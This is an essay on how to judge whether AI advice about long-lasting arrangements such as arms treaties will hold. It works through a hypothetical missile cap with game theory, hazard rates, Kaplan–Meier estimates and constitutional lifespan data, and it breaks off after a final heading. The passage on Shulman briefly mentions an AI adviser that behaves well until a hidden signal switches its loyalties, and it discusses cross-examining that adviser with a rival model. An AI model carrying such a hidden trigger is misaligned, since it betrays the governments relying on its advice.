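# Will the solution last? Judging AI advice whose consequences run for decades

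## What it means to say that an outcome will last

Governments ask their advisers what a proposed treaty or policy would achieve and whether the achievement would last. Whether it would last is hard to judge when the outcome lies decades away, because nobody can wait to see if the adviser was right. Political scientists, economists, ecologists and students of forecasting have each worked on parts of this problem, which takes a new form now that AI systems also serve as advisers. An *arrangement* is whatever the advice proposes to set up and keep, such as a treaty, a constitution, a policy or a currency rule. Its *durability* is how long it keeps doing what its makers set it up to do, whether or not it formally remains in force. The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and being able to judge it.

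Suppose two rival states each own a few hundred long-range missiles of a new type, and each fears that the other will build a hundred more. They consult an AI adviser, which recommends a cap of 500 missiles a side, with inspectors from each state counting the other's missiles every year. The adviser adds that the cap will be stable for 30 years. Ministers on both sides must decide whether to believe this prediction, and few of them will still be in office when the 30 years are up.

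"Stable" could mean that neither state would gain by leaving now, that the cap would recover from a disturbance, or that it will still be working in 30 years. The ministers need to know whether it will still be working then, and an adviser can have excellent evidence for the first two claims but none for the third.

### Neither side gains by leaving

*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes an agreement that lasts only while each party believes it is better off continuing than ending it. No court enforces the agreement. The parties decide whether a violation has occurred, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement. A party tempted to cheat therefore weighs what it would gain against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out. Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models compliance with an international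 agreement as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which cheating gives a player the best result in any single round, although both players do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

The missile cap fits this form with some made-up numbers. Suppose each state values a year under the cap at 3, a year of open arms race at 1, and a year of secret cheating while the other complies at 5. The other state discovers the cheating at the end of that year, and both race from then on. Each state values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. Keeping the cap forever is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in total. Cheating is worth 5 now and 9 for the race that follows, or 14 in total. Neither state wants to cheat, so the cap is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given how the other would respond to a breach.

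Now suppose that in every year there is a 3 percent chance that a third state starts building the same missile. Once that happens, a year under the cap is worth 0 to each of the original two, since they stand still while the newcomer builds. A year of racing is still worth 1, so both leave. Would two states that know all this still keep the cap today? Its value to each, V, has to satisfy

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.97 × V + 0.03 × 10),

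where 10 is the worth of racing for ever from next year on. The solution is about 25.7, far above the 14 from cheating. In every year before the third state arms, then, the adviser can truthfully report that neither side gains by leaving. Yet the chance that the cap gets through 30 such years is 0.97 to the power of 30, or about 40 percent. The cap is self-enforcing for the whole of its life and will more likely than not be dead by the date the adviser named.

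The 3 percent is a *hazard rate*, the chance that an arrangement still working at the start of a year fails during that year. The 40 percent is a *survival probability*, the chance that the arrangement is still working after a given number of years.

The second version of the game does yield an answer about year 30, so a game theorist could fairly argue that a full enough analysis of incentives covers durability. But that answer depends on the 3 percent, which someone had to put in and which cannot be derived from the payoffs. The figure has to come from knowledge of third states and missile programmes, and an adviser that has worked out the incentives very carefully may not have thought about it.

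Believing the adviser can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon argues that when states care a good deal about later years (a long "shadow of the future"), an agreement is easier to enforce, but they can also bargain harder and delay because they will live with the terms for longer. The more firmly the two ministers believe that the agreement will last 30 years, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

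### The arrangement recovers

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) distinguished recovery from persistence. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with more stable systems returning faster and fluctuating less. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist.

Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It has had six outbreaks since the early 1700s and is very rare in between. An outbreak destroys the mature balsam fir but spares most of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back and eventually feeds the next outbreak. The budworm's numbers are highly unstable, and he argues that the forest community persists because of these swings.

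Other systems, by contrast, stay steady for a long time and then change after a small disturbance. A small crater lake in Italy kept the same low level of biological productivity while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the whole lake changed abruptly. A generation earlier, the lake's long record of steadiness would have seemed good evidence that it would stay the same.

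Holling explains that a system returns to its usual state only from within a certain range of conditions, which he calls a domain of attraction. If it is pushed past the boundary, it settles into a different state. A claim that a system will recover is therefore incomplete unless it is clear what the system would recover from. The missile cap might recover well from a late inspection, a spy scandal or a disputed count, but ten years of such recoveries would be little evidence that it could survive a third state arming. A treaty with frequent public quarrels may also outlast a quiet one. Forests are only an analogy here, and Holling's data cannot show which treaties last, but the distinction carries over, as does the warning against mistaking calm for durability.

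### On paper and in function

Whether a claim that something will still be there on a given date is true depends on what counts as still being there. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organizations from 1950 onwards by their activity. A living organization, in her scheme, meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its mandate. A "zombie" keeps its offices open and continues some operations, but its output is well below its stated goals. A dead one never meets, though it may still exist in name. She found about 52 percent alive, nearly 38 percent zombies and about 10 percent dead. Researchers who record only whether an organization exists miss most of these differences. The Arab Maghreb Union went dormant four months after its founding and at one point went eighteen years without a full meeting, yet one widely used dataset codes it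 as "1" (existing) from its establishment onwards.

The choice changes the *base rate*, which is how often an event happened in a *reference class*, the set of past cases someone treats as comparable to the present one. If failure means death, the base rate in Gray's class is 10 percent. If it means no longer doing the job, the rate for the same organizations is 48 percent. For a much wider class, all the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815, *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a count of 200 terminated out of 534, or 37 percent. None of these figures applies directly to the missile cap. Gray notes that bare treaties, which have no staff or budget to maintain, need their own criteria, and the count since 1815 mixes organizations that have had two centuries to fail with others that have had only a few years.

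Function can also be hard to judge. The Economic Community of West African States was founded in 1975 to integrate the region's economies, achieved little on trade, and turned to security in 1990. Gray reports that its peacekeeping structure is now widely regarded as the most effective in Africa. By the definition of durability above, the original arrangement failed, however well its successor works. Gray's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), adds that a stagnant organization has not necessarily failed, because as long as it keeps meeting, it retains legal authority and institutional memory that it can use when conditions improve. Gray proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with their past levels. Someone judging the missile cap could compare the number of completed inspections in the same way.

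The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows that an inspected cap can stay in force after inspections stop, and that some of its effect can continue after it expires. The treaty entered into force in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Inspections halted during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026), and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. For its last three years, the treaty was in force but its verification was largely inactive. After it expired on 5 February 2026, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, so some of the restraint continued for a time. Half a year later, the two countries still had no arms control agreement, according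 to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). New START lasted 15 years as a legal text, and both governments said that they had observed its numerical limits, but it did not last that long as an inspected cap.

### Why AI advice makes the question pressing

Ministers have always had to take long-range advice on trust, but how much of it they take, and from whom, may change. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, discussed this in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. He expects political leaders to have AI advisers that their own allies have built, or at least audited, and to listen to them because they want policies that work. In his example, the Covid-19 pandemic, a credible adviser would have told a president how much harm each month of vaccine delay would do and which office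 was causing the delay. It would also have made a risky decision easier for the president to defend, since voters could see what the advice had been.

In that example, people learn the truth within months or by the next election, soon enough to expose a bad adviser. But if the adviser makes its claim about the missile treaty in January 2027, the outcome is due in January 2057. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, so nobody can use the result to correct the system that gave the advice.

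Shulman calls the ability of different parties to trust an AI's honesty a potentially "absolutely critical linchpin", and he considers the case of two hostile states. If both have the technology, each can train its own adviser. The problem is harder earlier on, when one state is ahead, because the other cannot fully check the leading state's model, which might behave well until a hidden signal switches its loyalties. As a partial remedy, Shulman suggests having the weaker side's model cross-examine the stronger one, since checking an argument is easier than finding it. He also expects that if rival camps separately train models for predictive accuracy, the models will reach the same answers and onlookers will find that agreement persuasive.

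These are good defences against a dishonest adviser, but they do less against an honest one that is wrong. Two models trained on the same past can make the same mistake about 2057, and Shulman himself notes in the interview that there is "only one history" to train on. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises the sceptic's argument that even the cleverest forecaster may be unable to answer some social questions in advance. Shulman replies that some people already forecast better than others, so there is a skill to improve. That is a fair answer to the claim that no skill exists, but it doesn't show how many years ahead a skilled forecaster can predict.

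The same gap appears in work that supports the idea. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines every government listening to AI advisers that help it find agreements which promote stability. He has doubts, partly because it may be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise. A reader commenting on his later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that AI systems can become superhuman where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, and lag in fields such as "long-horizon real-world strategy". No experiment supports the comment, but a question about a 30-year treaty offers very little feedback.

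### Rewriting the sentence so that it can fail

If outcomes cannot correct the adviser in time, the ministers can at least insist on a claim that an outcome could contradict. "The cap will be stable for 30 years" is not such a claim. If one state leaves in year 12, a defender of the advice can say that the cap was stable until circumstances changed. If both states stay in but stop the inspections, he can say that the treaty is still in force. A usable version, with invented figures, might read as follows.

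The treaty enters into force on 1 January 2027. There is a 70 percent probability that none of these events will occur before 1 January 2057:

1. *Withdrawal.* Either state leaves the treaty, suspends its participation, or lets the treaty lapse without a successor whose cap is as low.
2. *Measured breach.* Two annual counts in a row put either state above 500 missiles, or 24 months pass without a completed inspection.
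3. *A cap that no longer limits.* Either state can deliver more warheads at long range, by all its weapons together, than 500 of the capped missiles could carry on the day the treaty began.

A panel of three rules on each condition from published evidence. Each state names one member, and the two members choose the third.

Withdrawal and breach need separate entries because the law treats them differently. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains that a state may lawfully suspend or abandon a treaty that another party has materially violated, while international law treats most other unilateral departures as breaches. If a forecast mentioned only breaches, a treaty that both states had lawfully left would count as a success. The clause on lapsing covers treaties that expire on schedule without a replacement, as New START did.

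The 24-month limit on missed inspections is also needed because without inspectors there are no counts, and so no breach can be measured. Its starting point has to be clear, since accounts differ on when New START inspections stopped. TRT World dates the halt to the pandemic, whereas Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) describes verification as largely dormant since 2023, when Russia stopped allowing inspections and halted data exchanges. The phrase "completed inspection" means that the 24 months run from the last visit, as in TRT World's account, rather than from Russia's refusal.

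The condition about a cap that no longer limits capability is the easiest to leave out, because the parties can comply with a treaty while the danger shifts to weapons it doesn't cover. As New START expired, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno said that its limits no longer fitted the nuclear landscape. He pointed to Russia's tactical weapons and China's build-up, neither of which the treaty's warhead limit covered. DiNanno was defending his government's refusal to extend the treaty, so his remark is partly advocacy. That is a good reason to agree on how to measure capability when a treaty is signed, before either side has an interest in the answer.

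It is also why the forecast needs a judge. President Trump said New START was being "grossly violated", although both sides said they were observing its numerical limits. Telser's self-enforcing agreement has no umpire, and the two missile states may well refuse to accept one for the treaty itself. But the panel rules only on whether the forecast came true, and cannot order anyone to comply or forbid anyone to leave.

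The ministers also need a forecast for the world without the treaty. If the two states would have stopped at 400 missiles anyway, for lack of money, a cap that holds for 30 years has achieved nothing. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if the parties take a given action, for comparison with what will happen if they do not. The event has to be one that could occur with or without the treaty, which rules out withdrawal from the treaty. The ministers might therefore ask how likely it is that, before 2057, neither state will exceed 500 missiles or find a way round that limit. If the adviser says 75 percent with the treaty and 25 percent without, then by that estimate the treaty raises the chance by 50 percentage points.

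### Scoring the forecast

A stated probability also lets the ministers compare the adviser's beliefs with their own. A 70 percent chance of lasting 30 years amounts to a risk of failure of about 1.2 percent a year. A minister who thinks the risk of a third state arming is 3 percent a year on its own can then identify that risk as the source of the disagreement.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of 100 arrangements a 70 percent chance of still working on a stated date, about 70 of them should be. The usual measure of accuracy for single forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average the score over many questions, and lower is better. The 70 percent forecast scores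 0.09 if the cap meets its conditions until 2057 and 0.49 if it does not.

A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reported that on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, the best human forecasters then scored 0.086 and the best language models 0.103, after adjusting for question difficulty.

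Kučinskas and his co-authors explain that squaring the gap gives an adviser its best expected score when it states the probability it believes. An adviser that believes an outcome is 70 percent likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If it states 100 percent, which is roughly what "will be stable" means, it can expect a worse score of 0.30. If the gap were not squared, the adviser would do best by stating 100 percent whenever its belief was above 50 percent.

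The missile treaty forecast will yield only one score, in 2057, and a 0.09 could reflect judgement or luck. Half of the conditional forecast will never get a score, because if the states sign, nobody can observe the 30 years that would have followed if they had not.

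## How long comparable arrangements have lasted

To check whether the adviser's 70 percent is optimistic, the ministers can find out what share of past arrangements resembling the cap still worked after 30 years, and ask the adviser to justify any large difference. Medical researchers and engineers use the same approach, called *survival analysis*, to study how long patients live and machine parts last. Other researchers have since applied it to constitutions and states.

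### Small risks over 30 years

If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance that an arrangement fails within *T* years is

P(fail by T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

The arrangement has to survive every year, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. Even a 2 percent chance of failure each year means a 45 percent chance of failure within 30 years.

Most arrangements depend on several conditions holding at once. Suppose the cap depends on five, such as money for inspections and the absence of a third state with the same missile, and fails if any one of them fails. If each condition has a 99 percent chance of holding in any year and they fail independently, the cap has a 22 percent chance of lasting 30 years. Real conditions are seldom independent, since a single change of government might end three of them together. In the extreme case where all five could only fail together, the cap's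 chance would be 74 percent, the same as if it depended on one condition. If an adviser lists five safe conditions without explaining how they are connected, the cap's chance could therefore be anywhere between 22 and 74 percent.

Nobody knows the hazard rate exactly, and this uncertainty also changes the answer. Suppose the adviser thinks the cap's risk is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 4 percent a year. The chance of lasting 30 years is 94 percent at the lower risk and 29 percent at the higher one, so the overall chance is the average, 62 percent. Averaging the two risks first, to get 2.1 percent a year, wrongly gives 53 percent. The error grows with the horizon. Over a century, the correct method gives 42 percent and the wrong one gives 12 percent, because nearly all the chance of survival comes from the lower-risk case. The ministers should therefore ask for the range of risks the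 adviser considers plausible, since its single best guess will make the cap look more fragile than the adviser believes.

### Arrangements that have not ended yet

Any list of arrangements made in the past will include some that are still running. Statisticians call these cases *censored* because their final lifespan is unknown, except that it is at least their present age.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians find ten earlier inspected caps. Four failed, after 5, 12, 20 and 28 years. Six are still running, at ages 3, 8, 15, 25, 32 and 40. Someone who looked only at the failed caps would conclude that no cap lasts 30 years. Someone who instead counted the caps still running would put the chance of lasting 30 years at 60 percent, although four of those six have yet to reach that age.

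The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it. At each age when a cap failed, the analyst calculates what share of the caps that had reached that age got past it. Multiplying these shares together gives a *survival curve*.

| Age at failure | Caps known to have reached that age | Share that got past it | Estimated survival beyond that age |
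|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 12 | 7 | 6/7 | 76% |
| 20 | 5 | 4/5 | 61% |
| 28 | 3 | 2/3 | 41% |

The estimated chance that a cap lasts 30 years is 41 percent. This estimate is shaky because its last step is based on three caps. If the cap that failed at 28 years had lasted past 30, the estimate would be 61 percent. A cruder method divides the 4 failures by the 188 total years of observation, which gives a failure rate of 2.1 percent a year. If that risk is constant, the chance of lasting 30 years is 52 percent.

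Published figures often ignore censoring. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), citing a paper by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, reported that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. The 900 include every constitution adopted after 1914, none of which could have turned 100 by the time of the article, so 14 out of 900, or under 2 percent, is not the survival rate.

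The Kaplan–Meier estimate can also be wrong, because it assumes that the cases still running face the same risks at each age as the older ones did. If the three youngest caps on the invented list belong to a more dangerous period than the rest, the curve will overstate their chances of lasting.

### National constitutions

The fullest count covers national constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force.

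In this count, a constitution fails when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. This formal rule sometimes misleads. South Korea has thoroughly revised its constitution by amendment, whereas Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. On average, though, the rule tracks real change. Elkins and his co-authors compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor, against 0.98 between a text before and after a year of amendments. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't count a constitution as failed if it stops working in practice but remains in force. Gray's zombie organizations create the same problem for a simple count of survivors.

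One paper estimates that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18 and that 19 percent are left at age 50, though elsewhere it gives the second figure as 25 percent. About 7 percent do not reach their second birthday.

Other writers usually quote a figure of 19 years, which comes from a later book by the same three scholars, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009). The publisher's description of the book says that only half of constitutions live more than "nine years", while a University of Illinois page about the book has the same sentence with "nineteen". The shorter number may be a misprint, but it is also close to the median lifespan of eight years given in an October 2006 draft of the scholars' paper, where the mean was 14.9 years. A median that low could easily come from counting constitutions still in force at their present age, or from leaving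 them out.

*Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post by Elkins (2009), quotes the book's finding that a constitution's risk of dying peaks at age 15, at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year, and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. If the risk never exceeds 27 per 1,000, at least 59 percent of constitutions should still be in force at age 19. These rates and the median lifespan of 19 years therefore cannot both be right for the same set of constitutions.

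The table converts each figure into a chance of lasting 30 years, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year. The second row uses a crude estimate, the number of failures divided by the years of observation, from the data behind the 2007 paper's statistical model.

| Figure from Elkins and colleagues | Implied survival to 30 years |
|---|---|
| Half gone by age 8 (2006 draft) | 7% |
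| 571 replacements in 12,454 yearly observations (2007) | 24% |
| Half gone by age 18 (2007) | 31% |
| Half gone by age 19 (2009 book) | 33% |
| Risk never above 27 per 1,000 a year (2009 book) | at least 44% |

The 2006 median is best set aside because it was a draft figure, and a revision within a year more than doubled it. In the other estimates, the chance of lasting 30 years ranges from a quarter to a little under a half, and a median of about 19 years is a reasonable approximation within that range. An adviser that quotes 19 years as an exact finding has not looked closely. It could also calculate a new median from the Comparative Constitutions Project's free dataset, which runs to 2025 and covers over 20,600 country-years, according to the project's announcement, *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*

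### Whether risk rises or falls with age

These conversions assume that an old arrangement is as likely to fail next year as a new one. Elkins and his co-authors thought the risk could rise with age, as a constitution drifts out of step with the country it governs, or fall, as people get used to it and it gains stature. In their 2007 estimates, the risk falls overall. Half of all constitutions are gone by age 18, which implies a risk of about 3.8 percent a year, while the further losses up to age 50 imply only 2 to 3 percent a year. The timing of peak risk is too uncertain to plan around, since the 2007 paper shows peaks near ages 10 and 35, while the passage from the book describes a single peak at 15.

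States seem to follow a different pattern. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues analysed the lifespans of 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). They found that the risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to a summary on the website Resilience, a second database of 291 polities gave similar results.

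How long a state lasted depends heavily on what counts as its end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the collection that Scheffer's team used, which has since grown to more than 440 states. Kemp took the start and end dates from what historians broadly agree on, so an "end" may be the collapse of political and economic life, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp says the dataset's collapses still need to be separated from changes of ruling elite.

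Kemp also reviews two smaller studies, which reached different conclusions about how risk changes with age. Samuel Arbesman examined 42 ancient empires and found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their lifespans followed a power law, with many short lives and a few very long ones, which implies that risk falls with age. Researchers have found rising, constant and falling risk in overlapping parts of history, depending on which states they included.

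The average risk in a group can also fall when no single arrangement is getting safer. Suppose half of a large group of caps have a 0.2 percent risk of failing each year and the other half have a 4 percent risk. The average risk at the start is 2.1 percent. The fragile caps tend to fail first, so after 30 years about 76 percent of the survivors are the safer kind and the average risk has dropped to 1.1 percent, though each cap's own risk hasn't changed. This sorting effect may account for some of the apparent hardening of constitutions.

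Sorting can only lower the average risk over time, so it cannot explain the rise that Scheffer found, but the choice of cases might. Kemp includes a state only if its institutions could function without relying on its ruler's charisma. This rule probably excludes many realms that collapsed when their founder died, and leaving out early collapses makes young states look safer than they were. Scheffer's team left out the most recent states, partly because they still exist, as he explained in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). Excluding survivors can make old age look more dangerous than it is. His second reason was that the dynamics of states have changed fundamentally since the period studied, which also limits how far the result applies to modern governments.

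Long survival is evidence that an arrangement will keep lasting, mostly because it shows which kind of arrangement it is. When it is signed, a cap that is equally likely to be the safe or the fragile kind has a 62 percent chance of lasting 30 years. After ten years without failure, its chance of lasting *another* 30 is 68 percent, and after 30 years it is 79 percent. The first ten years raise the chance by only six percentage points because even a fragile cap survives that long about two times in three. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, which would no longer be true once a third state began to arm.

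### What to compare the cap with

Every base rate depends on the reference class chosen, and there is no formula for choosing one. The missile cap is an arms treaty, but it is also an agreement between rivals, an international arrangement with inspectors, and a set of political rules written to bind future governments. Each description groups it with different arrangements, which have lasted for different lengths of time. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference class problem*.

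Even among constitutions, average lifespans vary widely by region. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, calculated averages of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, 52 in Oceania and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. He counts constitutions still in force at their present age, so their full lifespans will be longer. The next table compares his figures with those of Elkins and his co-authors and of Scheffer, again on the assumption that the risk stays constant over time.

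| Reference class | Published figure | Implied survival to 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutions in Africa (Elkins and colleagues) | mean 10.2 years | 5% |
| Constitutions in Latin America and the Caribbean (Jones) | mean 15.2 years | 13% |
| Constitutions that are hard to amend (Elkins and colleagues) | 13% reach age 50 | 29% |
| Constitutions in Western Europe (Elkins and colleagues) | mean 32 years | 39% |
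| Constitutions in Western Europe and North America (Jones) | mean 43 years | 49% |
| Constitutions in Oceania (Jones) | mean 52.2 years | 56% |
| Constitutions that are easy to amend (Elkins and colleagues) | 70% reach age 50 | 81% |
| Premodern states (Resource) | mean 200 years | 86% |

An adviser can reassure or alarm people by choosing which class of past arrangements to cite, since 80 percent may have lasted in one class and only 10 percent in another. The easiest protection is to choose the classes before anyone calculates the rates, and then report the rate for every class.

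Some rows deserve more weight than others. The figures for easy and hard amendment come from a statistical model that holds other factors constant, and the two classes are one standard deviation above and below the average. Countries where politicians readily agree on amendments may differ from the rest in ways the model does not capture, so the gap may overstate the effect of a flexible text. The row for premodern states covers a different kind of thing, since a state usually outlives several of its constitutions. It would be odd to expect a treaty to last as long as the governments that signed it, let alone the states.

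Even within one region, the average lifespan of a constitution depends on whether the analyst averages over countries or over constitutions. Jones reports that prewar constitutions in Latin America and the Caribbean lasted about 18 years on average. That figure matches an average of country averages, which describes a typical country and counts the Dominican Republic, with 23 short-lived prewar constitutions, as much as Brazil, with five. Averaging over the 180 prewar constitutions in his country tables gives about 12 years for a typical constitution. If a few pairs of rivals have signed most of the agreements on the list for the missile treaty, the analyst must likewise choose whether to average over pairs or over agreements.

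The two sources are both careful counts of constitutions, but they seem to disagree about whether modern ones last longer. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions written since 1945 had a risk of ending about 70 percent higher than those from before 1919, after allowing for other differences. Jones found that in most of the countries he tabulated, postwar constitutions have lasted longer than prewar ones. This may be partly because he looked at three groups of countries and left out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. He also had 19 more years of data, during which many postwar constitutions grew older.

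Other kinds of arrangement need other definitions of failure. A currency peg, which is a promise to hold an exchange rate fixed, fails on the day the central bank devalues the currency or lets it float. A peace agreement fails when fighting resumes, but somebody has to decide how much fighting counts. An alliance can look healthy for decades, then fail when an enemy attacks a member and its ally doesn't help. The unit of time also matters. Elkins and his co-authors recorded events by calendar year, which left out only the few constitutions that began and ended in the same year, but a yearly count of currency pegs could miss many that broke within months.

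One advantage of the cap over an alliance is that inspectors test it every year, so its record should reveal a failure early. A year without reported problems is stronger evidence that the cap is working if the inspection was completed.

The count of terminated international organizations cited earlier seems to be the closest comparison so far, but calculating a hazard rate from it would also require each organization's age.

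### A starting range for the missile cap

There have been too few inspected weapons limits between two rivals to estimate a survival curve from them, so the ministers have to reason from less similar arrangements, such as constitutions. Constitutions worldwide imply a risk of ending of roughly 3 to 4.5 percent a year. Those in the longest-lived regions imply about 2 percent, and the easily amended ones under 1 percent. A range of 1 to 4 percent a year seems a fair place to start, though another analyst could reasonably choose a different one. That range gives a 29 to 74 percent chance of surviving 30 years. If the ministers think risks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent are equally likely, the average chance is about 50 percent.

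Two differences are reasons to lower that figure, and a third is a reason to raise it. First, the counts of constitutions include only formal replacement or suspension, whereas the forecast for the cap also fails if inspections lapse for 24 months or if other weapons make the limit meaningless. Second, either of the two states can end the treaty alone, so if each has a 1 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the treaty's risk that year is about 2 percent. Third, the forecast allows the states to replace the treaty with a successor whose cap is as low, which the constitutional count would treat as a failure.

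One real case, the New START treaty, ended in its fifteenth year. That outcome is more than twice as likely at a risk of 4 percent a year as at 1 percent, so it makes the higher risks somewhat more probable. If the ministers start by treating the four risks as equally likely, taking this treaty into account lowers the average chance that the arrangement lasts from about 50 percent to about 44. They should not rely heavily on this one case, since New START came to mind because it had just expired, and choosing cases for that reason makes treaties look shorter-lived than they are.

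New START also ended on a scheduled date, and a constant yearly risk describes such treaties poorly. Suppose the missile cap has to be renewed after 10 and 20 years, and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success. The cap then has at most a 64 percent chance of surviving both. The adviser's 70 percent would be too high, whatever the base rates, so the ministers should read the treaty's clause on duration before they argue about reference classes.

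If the treaty has no such dates, 70 percent falls inside the starting range but close to its upper end. To defend that figure, the adviser has to explain why this cap should fail at little more than 1 percent a year when most comparable arrangements have failed at two or three times that rate.

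## How a stable arrangement becomes unstable

Base rates average over failures with many different causes, so they don't show what usually ends agreements like the missile cap. Economists, political scientists and ecologists have described several ways an arrangement that nobody wants to leave can change so that somebody does.

### Compliance until the day it stops

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen without warning. In the earlier missile example, a year under the cap is worth R = 3 to a state, a year of cheating alone is worth T = 5, and a year of racing is worth P = 1. The state gives next year's benefits a weight of *d* relative to this year's. As before, one breach starts a permanent race.

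Complying for ever is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). Cheating yields T once and P in every later year, or T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With those payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5, so the cap holds easily even if the states become slightly less patient and *d* falls to 0.8. Complying is then worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

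Suppose T grows by 3 percent a year, perhaps because missiles become more accurate, which makes a hidden hundred of them more useful. With *d* at 0.8, complying remains the better choice until T passes 11, after about 27 years. Until then neither state has a reason to cheat and the inspectors find nothing, so anyone judging the cap by its record would grow more confident every year.

T is a *slow variable*, a condition that changes little from year to year but determines over decades whether an arrangement lasts. When the arrangement fails depends heavily on how fast T grows and how patient the states are.

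| Yearly growth of T | Years until cheating pays, d = 0.7 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 40 | 72 |
| 3% | 14 | 27 | 49 |
| 4% | 11 | 20 | 37 |

Nobody can measure a government's patience or its gain from cheating well enough to choose between these cells. The model is useful for showing what to watch, but an adviser that used it to predict the year of a breakdown would be claiming too much.

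The 27 years also depend on both states treating each year's T as permanent. Suppose instead that both can foresee that in year 27 each will cheat whatever the other has done. Complying in year 26 then earns no future cooperation, and each does better by cheating that year as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the cap fails at once.

Real governments do not know the date, which makes the problem milder. If each state thinks there is a chance *q* that cooperation will end next year whatever it does, the weight it puts on future cooperation falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *q*). When T is 5, the cap can last if *q* is no higher than 37.5 percent. Once T has reached 10, after 23 or 24 years, that limit is less than 3 percent. A rumour that would have done no harm in the first year could end the cap in the twenty-fourth. An adviser that published an accurate date of failure might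 make the cap fail sooner.

### Institutions that weaken their own supports

The treaty itself may make T grow. If both states stop paying for missile defences because the cap seems to make them unnecessary, a hidden stock of missiles becomes more valuable every year. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, call this kind of condition a quasi-parameter. Someone asking whether people will comply this year can treat it as fixed, but over decades the institution changes it.

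An institution reinforces itself if the changes it causes widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep to it, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. In both cases, people behave as before until the actual circumstances fall outside the range. Greif and Laitin give three reasons for this. People cannot observe most of the conditions that support the institution, so they judge by what others do. They have little attention to spare for rules that seem to work. And even someone who notices the change does not know which new rule the others would follow. An institution that undermines itself therefore declines gradually but appears to fail suddenly, often in a crisis.

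The main example is medieval Genoa, where two leading clans shared power from 1096 because each feared the other's soldiers. Cooperation made the city rich, which made control of it more valuable, and the clans fortified their quarters and recruited followers. From 1154 a threat from the Holy Roman Emperor held them together. When civil wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, Genoa faced roughly the same low level of outside danger as before 1154, when it had been peaceful, but this time it fell into a long civil war.

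In 1194 Genoa's clans agreed to hire an outsider each year, the *podestà*, who brought his own soldiers and collected his pay at the end of his term. He had reason to stop any clan from seizing the city, since a clan in control would no longer need to pay him. The arrangement kept the peace for a time, but the clans went on arming, and it eventually collapsed. Venice chose its ruler through a long series of lotteries and committees and shared the profits of office among all the important clans. Its clans gained little from building private forces, and they lost importance over time.

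Greif and Laitin explain two outcomes they already knew, so the comparison cannot show how common self-undermining is, but it does suggest where to look for it. Genoa's fortified houses and networks of followers were visible while the peace still held. For the missile cap, the equivalents would be idle production lines kept ready, or civilian rockets that a state could quickly convert. The ministers could also ask whether a crisis that the treaty survived in year 5 would end it in year 20.

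### How people respond to calm and to rules

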